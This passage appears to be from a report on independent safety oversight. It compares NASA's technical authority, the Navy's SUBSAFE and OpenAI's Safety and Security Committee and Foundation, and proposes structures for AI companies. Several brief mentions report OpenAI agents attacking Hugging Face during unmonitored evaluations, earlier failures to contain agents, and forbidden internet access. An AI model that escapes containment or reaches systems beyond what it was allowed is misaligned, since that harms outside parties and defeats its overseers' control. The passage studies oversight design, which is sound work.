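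As a result, nobody noticed a clear trend. In the shuttle's first nine flights, engineers found one problem with the O-rings in these joints. From the tenth flight to the twenty-fifth, Challenger's last, more than half had one. Marshall had the data but had not put it together. After serious damage to similar seals in 1985, Marshall also placed a formal constraint on the next six launches. The rules required it to tell the managers above it, but it didn't, and the launches went ahead.

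The commission thought that a properly working safety organisation might have prevented the accident. It would have needed both independence and enough people to study the data. As the number of flights grew, Marshall's safety workforce had been shrinking, partly because NASA had declared the shuttle "operational" and expected it to need less checking.

NASA created a safety office at its headquarters in July 1986. But according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the office lacked direct authority, and safety staff elsewhere still depended on programmes and field centres for funding. Congress's auditors criticised this in 1990. Most of NASA's safety managers apparently wanted central funding, but NASA did not introduce it.

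### Columbia and the case for separate money

On 1 February 2003, the shuttle Columbia disintegrated on its way back to Earth, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had hit its wing during launch. Foam had been striking shuttles for 22 years, and managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem. When engineers asked for pictures of the damage while Columbia was in orbit, managers refused. The engineers had to prove that the shuttle was in danger without pictures that might have shown this. The board that investigated the accident thought managers should have had to prove that the shuttle was safe.

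The board blamed the weakness of the safety staff partly on how NASA paid for them. The shuttle programme bought safety services from the field centres, so its budget affected how much checking it received. At Johnson Space Center, one division chief represented the centre, the programme and headquarters, and had to independently assess his own activities. Safety staff who disagreed with the programme in a meeting usually faced people with more information and better ways to analyse it.

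NASA had also granted waivers for 3,233 of the 4,222 shuttle hazards it listed as able to destroy the vehicle and kill its crew, about three-quarters of the total. More than a third of those waivers had gone ten years without review. Many may have been reasonable, because engineers could not redesign or replace every part. But one more request is unlikely to get much attention when most of the hazards already have a waiver.

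The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Recommendations* called for an independent technical authority that would:

- set the technical standards for the shuttle programme
- be the only body that could grant waivers from them
- look for trends and analyse risks across the whole shuttle
- run the system for reporting hazards
- decide which events counted as anomalies
- verify independently that a shuttle was ready to launch.

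The authority would get its funding directly from headquarters and would have no responsibility for the programme's cost or schedule. Warwick quotes board member Stephen Turcotte as saying, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins."

Whoever decides what counts as an anomaly can affect how common a problem appears. NASA's main problem database included only the foam strikes that someone had declared anomalies, so the strikes looked rarer than they were. An AI company could make the same mistake if each research team decides for itself whether an agent's forbidden internet access is a safety incident or a glitch.

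A task force had suggested a simpler reform in 2002. An independent safety group would hold one of three "keys" needed for a launch, and NASA and its main contractor would hold the others. This resembles the poll before a rocket launch, in which a single "no-go" holds the countdown (Rosenbacke and colleagues). The board considered the third key useful but imperfect. A safety group that relies on the programme for its analysis may lack the evidence to justify using its power to refuse.

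### What NASA built and how it changed

By 2005 NASA had created an Independent Technical Authority. NASA's chief engineer held the authority and delegated it to individual experts, called technical warrant holders. Some were responsible for a system, such as the shuttle's propulsion, and others for an engineering discipline across the agency. They set requirements and approved or refused waivers. None reported to a project manager, and a headquarters fund paid for their work. On questions of human safety they had the same authority as a programme manager, and NASA's leaders settled disputes between the two.

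NASA also opened an Engineering and Safety Center that could carry out its own tests and analysis, according to its plan for returning the shuttle to flight (NASA, 2004). A task group reviewing NASA's progress concluded that the agency had met the intent of the board's management recommendations, according to a status report published by SpaceRef.

Michael Griffin, who became NASA's administrator in 2005, changed the system the following year. He ended the warrants and gave authority to the existing engineering departments, under the directors of the field centres. Requirements would now belong to the departments that knew each subject, not to a single person. Griffin also wanted to correct some engineers' belief that they owned every requirement, including what a mission should achieve. He left decisions about a mission's goals to the programme managers.

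Griffin's *The Role of Governance*, an article from about 2007, explains why NASA's programme managers and engineers needed separate chains of command. Programme managers want to finish on time and within budget, while engineers want to do things perfectly at any cost. Griffin argued that if either group controlled the other, its priorities would dominate and NASA would suffer. The two chains therefore met only at the top of the agency.

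Three groups had to certify each flight. The technical authority certified that the requirements were good enough for safe operation, and the programme manager certified that the project had met them. Safety staff then checked the programme manager's claim.

Griffin's main example is the shuttle flight STS-121 in 2006. Programme managers decided to launch, but officials in the other chain appealed because they were worried about foam from the fuel tank. The two sides could not agree, so the decision went to Griffin, who let the flight go ahead. It returned safely, but one safe flight is little evidence of how large the risk was. The appeal was an improvement on Columbia, where some engineers' worries never reached the managers in charge. The case also shows that the authority could challenge a programme manager but could not hold a launch that the administrator wanted.

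Griffin's reform brought the authority closer to the engineers who did the work but made it somewhat less independent of the projects. A warrant holder paid by headquarters has less to lose from arguing with a project than an engineering department that works with that project every day.

The replacement system has separate technical authorities for engineering, for safety and mission assurance, and for health and medicine, according to NASA's training slides, *Technical Authority Process*. The system has not prevented every poor decision. In 2024 two astronauts flew to the International Space Station on a test flight of Boeing's Starliner and had to return on a different spacecraft. An internal review and NASA's safety panel both criticised how the agency made decisions, and NASA replaced two senior spaceflight managers, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Two Top NASA Spaceflight Leaders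 Replaced*.

In February 2026, NASA reported that the panel had named technical authority among the factors behind the agency's biggest challenges. The panel wanted technical authority to have protection from cost and schedule pressure, consistent standards, enough resources and lasting support from leaders. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA’s 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk*, the panel also worried about staff losses and uncertain budgets.

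NASA (2026) announced another reorganisation in May. The associate administrator, Amit Kshatriya, also became chief engineer and kept control of the field centres. The departments that run missions now report directly to the administrator. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Announces Major Reorganization* (2026) quotes Scott Pace, an official from Griffin's time, who thought the changes looked reasonable. The new structure keeps the engineering and mission chains separate below the administrator. But Kshatriya is also NASA's most senior civil servant, and with so many duties he may have less time to argue about a doubtful waiver.

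### A simulation of the authority's decline

NASA asked researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to find ways to measure whether its 2005 authority was working. In *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems*, Dulac, Leveson and colleagues (2005) built a computer model of how factors such as launch pressure, staff skills and risk affect one another over time. One of the model's nine linked parts represented the authority, and others covered the launch rate, the age of the shuttles and how NASA learned from incidents.

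The links can form feedback loops. After a run of successful launches, managers expect more launches and start to think of safety as a solved problem, so they move money elsewhere. Risk then rises, but years may pass before an accident reveals it.

The researchers ran the model 200 times, each time randomly changing the authority's settings by up to 30% in either direction. In more than 75% of the runs, the authority kept risk low for a long time, although it slowly became less effective as people grew complacent. In the rest, it gained influence at first and then collapsed because of some combination of too little money, too few staff and too little support.

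After a collapse in the simulation, accidents became frequent and the agency put more resources into safety, but the authority had already lost too much credibility to make much difference. Its overworked staff granted large numbers of waivers so that flights could continue.

One cause of decline was a backlog of investigations. As incidents increased, staff had less time for each one and investigated less thoroughly. They then fixed fewer of the underlying problems, which led to more incidents. Dulac and colleagues suggested spreading technical decisions among more people to avoid this bottleneck.

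The model also helped to identify warning signs. A growing accumulation of waivers was a late one, because it became obvious only once risk was already rising fast. The number of open investigations gave earlier warning, but it would be misleading if staff had stopped reporting problems. The researchers also recommended watching whether the authority could still recruit the best engineers, who tend to know which jobs carry influence.

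The 75% figure depends on the researchers' equations and on their choice to vary the settings by 30%, so it does not mean that a real authority has a 75% chance of success. They based the model on accident reports, interviews and Leveson's long experience with NASA. They checked that each part behaved sensibly on its own, but left fuller validation to future work. An earlier version represented the authority by assuming better reporting, better safety reviews and more power for safety staff, so the fall in risk is unsurprising. The NASA programme that the team was studying paid for part of the research.

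NASA replaced the warrant system before anyone could check the simulation's long-term predictions against it. The simulation is still useful as a detailed account of how an authority could decline, and it gives managers specific things to check.

### Software verification and the three tests of independence

NASA has a separate site for checking software, the Katherine Johnson Independent Verification and Validation Facility, which has its own director. Verification means checking that software matches its specification, and validation means checking that it does what its users need. Software can pass verification but fail validation if the specification leaves out a situation that occurs in flight.

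A separate site and director help give the software checkers managerial independence. To meet NASA's other two tests, they also need their own methods and a budget that the project can't cut.

The same tests show where the people who checked the shuttle were weak.

| Checkers | Technical independence | Managerial independence | Financial independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle safety staff in 2003 | Weak: they could not do their own detailed analysis | Weak: a key manager also advised the programme | Weak: the programme paid for their services |
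| Technical warrant holders in 2005 | Partial: they were experts but relied on other people's analysis | Strong: none reported to a project manager | Strong: headquarters paid |
| The warrant holders' "trusted agents" in 2005 | Strong: they knew the systems well | Weak: they also worked for the projects | Partial: headquarters paid only for their work for the authority |

Dulac and colleagues considered the trusted agents a serious weakness. These engineers collected much of the information behind the warrant holders' decisions, but they also had project deadlines to meet. Even a completely independent warrant holder could make a bad decision because a busy agent had left something out.

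### SUBSAFE and other programmes that impressed the Columbia board

Two months after losing the submarine Thresher in 1963, the US Navy started SUBSAFE, a programme to prevent flooding and help submarines recover from it. The Navy limited how deep a submarine could go and how it could manoeuvre until it had passed an independent recertification. An AI company could similarly restrict an uncertified model to a few internal users and block its internet access, rather than choosing between a full release and none.

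SUBSAFE separates three responsibilities. A programme manager deals with cost and schedule, a technical authority owns the requirements, and a third organisation checks that the programme meets them. A programme manager who wants to change a requirement needs approval from the other two. The third organisation assesses management as well as design and construction, so a submarine's certificate doesn't depend only on what the builder reports.

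The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the Navy granted few waivers, partly because it kept its requirements clear and achievable. NASA's requirements were also clear, but managers could waive them more easily. The Navy mostly assessed safety by checking whether something met a fixed requirement rather than estimating how likely it was to fail, which leaves less room for optimistic estimates.

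The Navy's record of losses is harder to interpret. It lost a second submarine, Scorpion, in 1968, five years after SUBSAFE began. But the Navy recertified submarines one at a time, so the programme's start date doesn't show whether Scorpion was covered. Two losses are also too few for a useful statistical comparison. The board nevertheless concluded that SUBSAFE had proved its value.

It also studied Naval Reactors, which is responsible for the Navy's nuclear propulsion and had gone more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. Its director serves for at least eight years, longer than many of the commanders and politicians who might want a quick answer. Leaders ask for minority opinions, and if nobody offers one, managers have to critique the proposal themselves.

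The third example was the Aerospace Corporation, a government-funded research organisation that checks US Air Force launches from the design stage onwards and sends the Air Force a formal letter when a rocket is ready. Rockets checked this way failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. The board credited the checks with much of the difference, but the Air Force and commercial companies may also have had different rockets or budgets.

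The board chose all three examples from organisations with good safety records and looked for what they had in common. It did not look for organisations that had technical authorities and failed anyway. The examples therefore show that an organisation with a technical authority can keep an excellent safety record for many years, but not how much the authority contributed to that record.

### A technical authority in an AI company

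An AI company could divide its decisions as follows.

| Decision | Research or product team | Technical authority |
|---|---|---|
| What the model should do, its price and its launch date | Decides | No role |
| Which safety tests are compulsory, and the pass marks | Can propose changes | Decides |
| How to carry out the tests | Runs most of them | Repeats the most important ones with its own staff |
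| Whether to skip a test or safeguard | Asks, with reasons | Grants or refuses a waiver |
| Whether a strange event is a safety incident | Reports it | Decides |
| Whether the model meets the safety requirements | Supplies evidence | Certifies it or refuses |

The first row follows Griffin's distinction between what a mission should achieve and what makes it safe. An authority that argued about prices or features would soon lose the product teams' cooperation.

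The waiver rule could have made a difference before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during evaluations. OpenAI was running those evaluations without the monitors it used on many other runs. If a technical authority had required monitoring whenever a model used tools, a research lead who wanted to save computing power would have had to request a waiver, naming the run, the reason, a replacement safeguard and an expiry date. The authority might still have agreed, but someone outside the project would have considered the danger first. The expiry date would have forced someone to review the waiver later, which NASA often failed to do.

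A research lead who disagreed with a refusal could appeal to the chief executive. The company would keep the model on hold during the appeal and report any override to the board in writing, so that the authority's refusal was more than advice. The authority's requirements would cover training and internal use as well as releases, so it could act long before launch.

The authority would also need a reserved percentage of the company's computing power, so that the amount it gets grows with the company. The reservation has to be binding, or managers could withhold it, as they reportedly did with OpenAI's Superalignment team.

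If the research department runs the data centres and puts evaluations behind its own training jobs, the authority may not get its results until after the launch. It should therefore be able to start urgent tests at once. In quiet weeks it could lend its chips to researchers, provided they return them within a day. It would also need early access to each model, including a version that rarely refuses requests.

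The company could staff the authority with a permanent group of evaluators and part-time specialists from the research teams. The part-timers would face the same conflict as NASA's trusted agents. To reduce it, the authority could pay for a fixed number of their days and write part of their performance reviews. The board should have to approve any cut to the authority's budget, because otherwise the chief executive could weaken the authority without overruling any of its decisions.

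A submarine builder can work to clear requirements, but AI evaluators often have to judge an ability that nobody knows how to measure well. A technical authority could end up enforcing last year's tests on a model that behaves quite differently from earlier ones. It would need researchers to improve the tests and a way to replace bad ones quickly. It could start with requirements that are easy to check, such as keeping monitoring on, finishing every compulsory test and recording every incident.

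### Duplicated expertise and lost contact

Independent checking on this scale is expensive. The Aerospace Corporation had about 2,200 technical staff. An AI company's authority would be far smaller, but it would need biologists, security specialists and machine learning engineers who understand the project teams' work well enough to challenge it. Such people are scarce, and those who join the authority are unavailable to build safeguards. The company could limit duplicated work by having the authority repeat only the tests that matter most to a release.

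Distance from the work is a more serious problem. People who read only formal reports may miss a strange result that an engineer mentions over lunch. Research teams may also come to see safety as somebody else's job. Naval Reactors regularly moves important headquarters staff into field positions, which keeps them familiar with the equipment. An AI company could send its evaluators to work with a training team for a few months, then bring them back to check a different team's model.

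An authority can also be too strict or too slow. Dulac and colleagues listed both among the main risks to NASA's authority, along with approving something unsafe and making good decisions that the project ignores. They pointed out that excessive caution and delay would erode support for it. A company could let individual specialists decide routine waivers within a day and keep the difficult ones for a senior group. If the authority still has a growing backlog, or its best evaluators keep asking to move back to research, the board should promptly find out why.

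## A board committee that can delay a release

A company's board can also keep the power to delay a release. It usually gives the job to a small committee of directors, which can meet sooner than the full board and spend longer on technical detail. An executive who dislikes the committee's decision can't dismiss its members. But those members work part-time, and they learn about a model mainly from the people who want to release it.

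OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is the best-documented example of a board committee that can delay an AI developer's releases. Agreements with two state attorneys general describe its powers, and its chair has testified about how often it has delayed a model.

### From advisers to an independent committee

OpenAI's board created the committee on 28 May 2024, the same month both leaders of the Superalignment team left. OpenAI (2024) named four directors to lead it: Bret Taylor (chair), Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman, the chief executive. Five senior employees also joined, including the heads of preparedness, safety systems and security. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board.

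The first version of this committee had plenty of expertise but little independence. It reviewed OpenAI's safety work, and its members included the employees who ran that work and the chief executive, Sam Altman. A head of safety systems who thought a launch was too hasty would have had to say so in front of Altman.

The committee spent its first 90 days reviewing OpenAI's safeguards and recommended independent oversight, among other things. The board agreed in September 2024. Altman left the committee (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*), as did the employees who sat on it. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair.

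In October 2025, OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must also weigh a stated public purpose. A nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object to the reorganisation, on conditions that included keeping the committee in the nonprofit and confirming the committee's powers.

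| Date | Members | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Taylor (chair), D'Angelo, Seligman, Altman and five senior employees; the retired general Paul Nakasone joined in June | Recommend action to the full board |
| September 2024 | Kolter (chair), D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman | Delay a release, "along with the full board" |
| October 2025 | Kolter (chair) and three other directors | Require safeguards or halt a release |

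OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) left it unclear whether the committee could delay a model without the rest of the board. The 2025 agreements give the committee itself that power, but Kolter described them as largely confirming authority the committee already had (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel may have one of the most…*).

### The committee's powers

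The California Attorney General (2025) and OpenAI signed a memorandum that sets out the committee's powers in separate clauses. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) lists very similar conditions.

The committee reviews OpenAI's safety and security practices "with respect to model development and deployment". Because this includes development, members can ask about a training run months before there is a model to release.

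OpenAI's company and nonprofit must sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. That wording suggests the company can't act until the committee agrees. But the right has to be "consistent with current practice" before the reorganisation, so an outsider would need to know that practice to understand what the committee must approve. OpenAI has to give the contract to California's attorney general but doesn't have to publish it.

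OpenAI's committee can require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems". This power resembles a veto, since a model ships unless the committee acts. The committee can use it even if the model is within OpenAI's risk thresholds, which cover only a few severe dangers. A chatbot that worsened its users' mental health might not cross any of those thresholds, but Kolter told O'Brien that the committee's work covers mental health harms as well as weapons and cyberattacks.

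The clause mentions halting a release but not a training run or internal use. To stop an internal evaluation, the committee would have to rely on its approval right or its general power to require safeguards. This gap in the wording is important because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in internal evaluations.

The committee's chair must be a director of the nonprofit but not of the company. Kolter, the chair, can observe every meeting of the company's board and its committees. He also receives the information its directors regularly get, and anything else they're given about safety and security. So the directors can't easily discuss a rushed launch without him. But these rights don't help him find out about a problem that executives keep from the directors.

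On safety and security, the committee and OpenAI's directors may consider only the company's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not shareholders' financial interests. An executive therefore can't properly argue that a two-week delay would lose too many sales. The executive could still argue that the delay would help a less careful competitor, because that might affect humanity too. The committee would find this argument harder to reject, and commercial pressure could still influence its decisions this way.

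None of the clauses lets the company's executives override the committee. The nonprofit's board gave the committee its powers in a written resolution in September 2024. The board could presumably narrow those powers, but it must tell California's attorney general before making a material change.

### How a release reaches the committee

By the time a model reaches the committee, OpenAI's staff have tested it and the Safety Advisory Group has normally made its recommendation to management. Company leaders then brief the committee on the safety evaluations for each major release. The committee can ask for more data before its final review and can delay the release until the company has dealt with its concerns.

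In 2024, the committee looked at o1, one of OpenAI's early reasoning models. According to OpenAI, the committee reviewed both the test results and the criteria for deciding whether the model was fit to launch. Seeing both is useful because directors who learn only that a model passed can't tell whether the pass mark was too low.

OpenAI also promised the committee regular reports on current and future models, including findings from monitoring after release, and regular contact with the safety and security teams. This contact could protect members against selective briefings, since a director can ask an evaluator what a briefing left out. It would work best without the evaluator's manager in the room, but OpenAI did not promise private meetings in its announcement.

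Management also has some control over what reaches the committee. OpenAI promised briefings on "major" releases without defining the word, and an update that looks minor could still change a model's behaviour in an important way. A simple remedy would be to send the committee a list of all planned releases, including those management considers minor, and let it choose which to examine.

When the committee receives material also matters, because its members may have other jobs. Kolter runs a university department, and D'Angelo was chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora when he joined. If directors like these receive hundreds of pages a few days before a launch, they may have to choose between a superficial review and a delay. If they see the test plan at the start, they can ask for a missing test early enough that it doesn't delay the release.

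### Kolter's testimony

In November 2025, Kolter declined to tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever stopped or changed a release, because its proceedings were confidential. He answered the question six months later, when he testified in court in Musk v. Altman, a lawsuit that OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk had brought over the company's move towards profit.

Kolter told the court that there had been "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". According to the transcript quoted in Not For Private Gain, the committee had also delayed models many other times by asking for information or more data before its final review. Kolter said the company had not pushed back. Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial live for The Verge, also reported the two formal requests.

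This testimony is the best public evidence that the committee has used its power. By May 2026 the committee had been independent for about 20 months, so two formal requests suggest that it neither stopped models routinely nor approved all of them without question. But the testimony leaves out which models it delayed, for how long and why. Either request could have been for a two-day wait for a late test result or a two-month wait to repair a dangerous fault.

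The lack of pushback could mean that executives respect the committee, or that the committee has asked only for delays that cost the company little. Kolter spoke of requests rather than orders, and the company went along with them, so what would happen if it refused is untested. The testimony also suited OpenAI, which was defending itself against the claim that it had put profit ahead of its mission.

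Informal delays may matter more in practice than formal ones. A director can ask for the results of a missing test without accusing anyone of recklessness, and the request delays the launch while staff find the answer. But these delays are hard to count, so the committee would need to record each request and what changed as a result.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 3 September, covers tests for deception and obedience to restrictions, and how well people can monitor the model. It also covers outside evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. Under the procedure OpenAI announced in 2024, its leaders would have briefed the committee on the safety evaluations.

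The committee has the final say on releases such as Astra, according to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a report by the technology news site TechCrunch. The committee must therefore have either approved the model or chosen not to stop it. Outsiders can't tell from the release alone whether the committee first asked for more tests, demanded tighter safeguards or accepted management's plan unchanged.

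Kolter's testimony doesn't settle this either, because he gave it almost four months before the release. Astra had reached the Critical threshold, so the committee's review of it would be much better evidence of how the design works than two unexplained delays to unnamed models.

### Paul Christiano's appointment

On 9 September, within about a week of Astra's release, the AI researcher Paul Christiano announced that he was joining the nonprofit's board and the committee. He had led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI in line with human interests. Before Christiano's appointment, Kolter was the only AI researcher among the committee's four members.

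Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, subjectively estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at about 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three years. He wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, but that his appointment was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. A director with these views seems more likely to question a launch than one who thinks the risk is remote.

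Christiano is also a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that evaluates advanced models. The OpenAI Foundation stated that, as an adviser, he would recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The recusal applies to his government work, so he can still take part in the committee's decisions about OpenAI's models. It prevents him from testing a model for the government and then voting on its release, but the government also loses his help with evaluating any company's models.

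He attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer, so the committee has a second member who can hear the directors' discussions but has no duty to run the business.

### Criticism of the committee

Not For Private Gain published its criticisms in September 2026, shortly before Christiano's appointment. Its main complaint was that the committee consisted entirely of part-time directors, with no public evidence that they had any staff. The nonprofit had hired people to work on its philanthropy but apparently none to oversee the company.

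Nathan Calvin of the policy organisation Encode, one of the group's authors, had been more hopeful in November 2025, when he told O'Brien that he was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if the committee could hire staff.

At the trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". Not For Private Gain argued that this ignored the nonprofit's duty of oversight. But Taylor was answering a question about safety research, and the company employs the researchers. His answer is weak evidence about what the committee does, but it doesn't suggest that the nonprofit had a separate team checking the researchers' work.

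The committee should be able to get help if the board asks for it. The California memorandum requires the company to provide, free of charge, the staff, models and other resources that the nonprofit reasonably needs for its mission. If the company and the nonprofit disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides.

Kolter testified that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI. If the committee borrowed some of them, they would face the same conflict as NASA's trusted agents, because they work for the company that the committee oversees. The committee would depend less on management's summaries if it had even three or four permanent staff whom it hired and only it could dismiss. They would cost very little for a company of OpenAI's size.

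The group also criticised OpenAI for not publishing the contract behind the approval right or explaining what counts as a "safety and security" action. The decision to run cybersecurity evaluations without certain monitors shows why the term is hard to define. If that decision needed approval, the committee may have to approve hundreds of technical choices a year. If it didn't, the approval right excluded one of the decisions that made the Hugging Face attack harder to detect. A sensible contract might list a few kinds of internal work that always need approval, such as running a highly capable model without the usual monitoring.

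A third criticism concerns the weeks before that attack. Not For Private Gain found no public information on whether anyone told the committee about the earlier failures to contain OpenAI's agents. The leaders of the response did not know about some of the warning signs, so they couldn't have passed them on. If the committee did not know about a danger, it could not have used its power to halt a release in response.

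OpenAI said the committee would oversee the company's investigation of the incident. Сизов reports that Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents and that OpenAI did not answer TechCrunch's question about his view of them. Christiano's appointment adds expertise to the committee, but it does not by itself provide staff, make the contract public or create a faster route for warnings.

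Christiano's appointment may also have met a demand from Delaware and California. OpenAI had promised both states that, within a year of the reorganisation, a second director besides Kolter would serve only on the nonprofit's board. Christiano fits Delaware's wording, but California's refers to a "current" director, which could be read strictly to mean someone already on the board in October 2025.

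### Information that does not come through management

Board committees in other fields can hear bad news without relying on the chief executive. Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, describe how audit committees at listed American companies oversee internal auditors and set up procedures for complaints about accounting. An accountant who suspects fraud can use those procedures to reach the directors without first persuading the head of finance.

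Bank risk officers' regular reports to their boards serve the same purpose, and so did the outside expert who checked BP's reforms for its directors.

An AI company could copy all of these, but a complaints procedure works only if somebody realises something is wrong. The on-call staff who let OpenAI's evaluation continue in June 2026 had no reason to complain to the board about a decision they thought was right.

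Automatic reports would be more useful in such a case, because no manager would decide which incidents to include. The company's systems could send the committee's staff every severe alert, every case of forbidden internet access and every evaluation that ran without monitoring. Most entries would be harmless, so technical staff would need to look for patterns and bring the directors perhaps five or six serious cases a month.

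### A proposal to require safety committees by law

OpenAI's committee exists because its board created it and two attorneys general insisted on keeping it. Fan and Nguyen want state corporate law to require one at every AI startup. They cite the departures of safety researchers from OpenAI as evidence that its unusual structure, in which a nonprofit controls a business, had not worked. They argue that a compulsory committee would deal with safety more directly.

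Their model is the audit committee. The safety committee would have three members, all independent directors with expertise in AI safety. To help startups find them, the National Venture Capital Association, a trade body for investors in young companies, could publish a list of willing candidates. The committee would:

- keep up with the risks and benefits of AI, with help from experts inside and outside the company
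- review a set of compliance rules and recommend it to the full board
- require regular audits
- create a system for holding management to the rules.

Fan and Nguyen accept that this would cost startups money they need to build models, but they think the risk is serious enough to justify the expense. Three directors would cost very little compared with the billions that some companies spend on computing power. The expense could matter more to a startup with twenty employees and a fairly harmless product, so a law might apply only above a certain level of spending or capability.

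All three members of Fan and Nguyen's proposed committee would have to be safety experts, while only one of the four directors on OpenAI's committee was an AI researcher before Christiano joined. But the proposed committee would have less power than OpenAI's, because it would have no right to stop a release. It would recommend rules to a board that could include the chief executive and major investors, much as OpenAI's first committee did in 2024.

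They also differ on whom the committee serves. Fan and Nguyen want safety to be a priority of the board "for the benefit of the shareholders", whereas OpenAI's committee is not allowed to consider shareholders' financial interests. Shareholders benefit from avoiding lawsuits and scandals, so the two duties will often lead to the same decision. The duties conflict when a launch would be very profitable and most of the possible harm would fall on people outside the company.

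Independent experts may also be hard to find. Many people who know enough to challenge an AI developer have worked for one, received research money from one or own shares in one. A strict rule against past ties could have excluded Christiano, who used to work at OpenAI. A law could instead require directors to sell their shares in AI developers and wait a few years after leaving a company before they join its safety committee.

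Fan and Nguyen write about startups, so their proposed rule might not cover models that Google or Meta build. American companies can also choose which state's corporate law applies to them, so a developer could avoid the rule by moving its legal home to a state without one. A federal law, or a rule based on where a company sells its models, would be harder to avoid.

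## Separate boards and trusts above the company

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all promise that their AI will benefit humanity, as Lévesque points out in *Public Good or Private Gain?* (2026). Directors may be tempted to neglect that promise when keeping it becomes expensive. OpenAI and Anthropic have therefore each given a separate body a say over who their directors are. OpenAI's is a charity, the OpenAI Foundation, and Anthropic's is the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

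These bodies can replace the directors who choose the chief executive, which no safety or risk chief can do. But replacing directors can take weeks and throw a company into crisis, so it is a poor way to stop one faulty model. To do that, these bodies also need the power to hold a single release.

### How the OpenAI Foundation controls the company

The Foundation holds special Class N shares in the company that runs OpenAI's business. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, only the Foundation's board can appoint the company's directors while the Foundation holds those shares, and the board can also remove directors. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or a material part of its assets, or, with some exceptions, create new shares that carry a vote on directors.

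The Foundation's control of OpenAI's board doesn't depend on how much of the company it owns. In July 2026 it owned about 26%. Bracy (2026) points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could sell that stake and still control the board. Only the Foundation's directors can decide to give up the Class N shares.

Other shareholders have one way to resist the Foundation. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), a two-thirds vote of shareholders can also remove a company director, although shareholders other than the Foundation can remove no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If votes match ownership and the Foundation opposes the removal, the holders of about nine-tenths of the remaining shares would have to vote for it. The Foundation would then choose the replacement.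 Investors are therefore unlikely to take over the board this way, but they could remove a director if nearly all of them agreed.

Not For Private Gain welcomed the rule that OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission when deciding on safety and security, but criticised it for not explicitly covering other decisions, such as lobbying. Directors must ignore profits when deciding whether to release a model, but may still consider them when deciding whether OpenAI should lobby against a law on model releases.

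The Foundation could easily afford its own staff. In December 2026 The New York Times put the Foundation's wealth at $167 billion, the most of any American charity, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Most of that is its stake in OpenAI, so the Foundation has more to spend when the company's value rises. It will also receive extra shares if OpenAI's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years.

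*Not For Private Gain* warns that these extra shares could bias the safety committee towards fast releases. The directors would not keep the money, so the incentive is weaker than a personal bonus. But a director might sincerely believe that a few billion dollars more for medical research would justify a small risk.

### Two boards with nearly the same members

*OpenAI Report Card*, an assessment by critics of the 2025 reorganisation, reports that nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sat on the company's board in October 2026. These nine are therefore reviewing their own work when the Foundation considers how well the company's directors are doing their job.

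The exceptions are Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, and Paul Christiano. OpenAI had until 28 October 2026 to add the second Foundation-only director it had promised California and Delaware. In July 2026 it instead added two bank chief executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, to both boards, as Dina reported in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (2026).

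Christiano, who is only an observer on the company's board, joined the Foundation's board on 9 September, about seven weeks before the deadline. Even the report card, written by critics, accepts that his appointment met the requirement.

If the Foundation's board decides by simple majority, Kolter and Christiano would need the votes of four of the other nine directors to remove a company director. Without those votes, they can still object, ask awkward questions and have their disagreement recorded in the minutes, which is harder for someone who has already supported the same plan at a company meeting.

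Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training on their duties to each. The company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide it. Not For Private Gain doubts that even conscientious directors could always keep the two roles apart. It argues that if these directors are loyal mainly to the company, the Foundation's power to hire and fire directors is effectively meaningless.

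Some directors also have business ties to OpenAI. Not For Private Gain notes that Vélez and Vince run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, Adam D'Angelo owns shares in Cerebras, a chip company that signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the agreement with California. Most directors on the company's board must be independent, but the board itself decides whether a director's outside interests could compromise their judgement.

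An advantage of the overlap is that directors who attend the company's meetings hear about its plans as they develop, whereas a board of complete outsiders may hear about them much too late. OpenAI's earlier nonprofit board had that problem in 2022 and 2023.

### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

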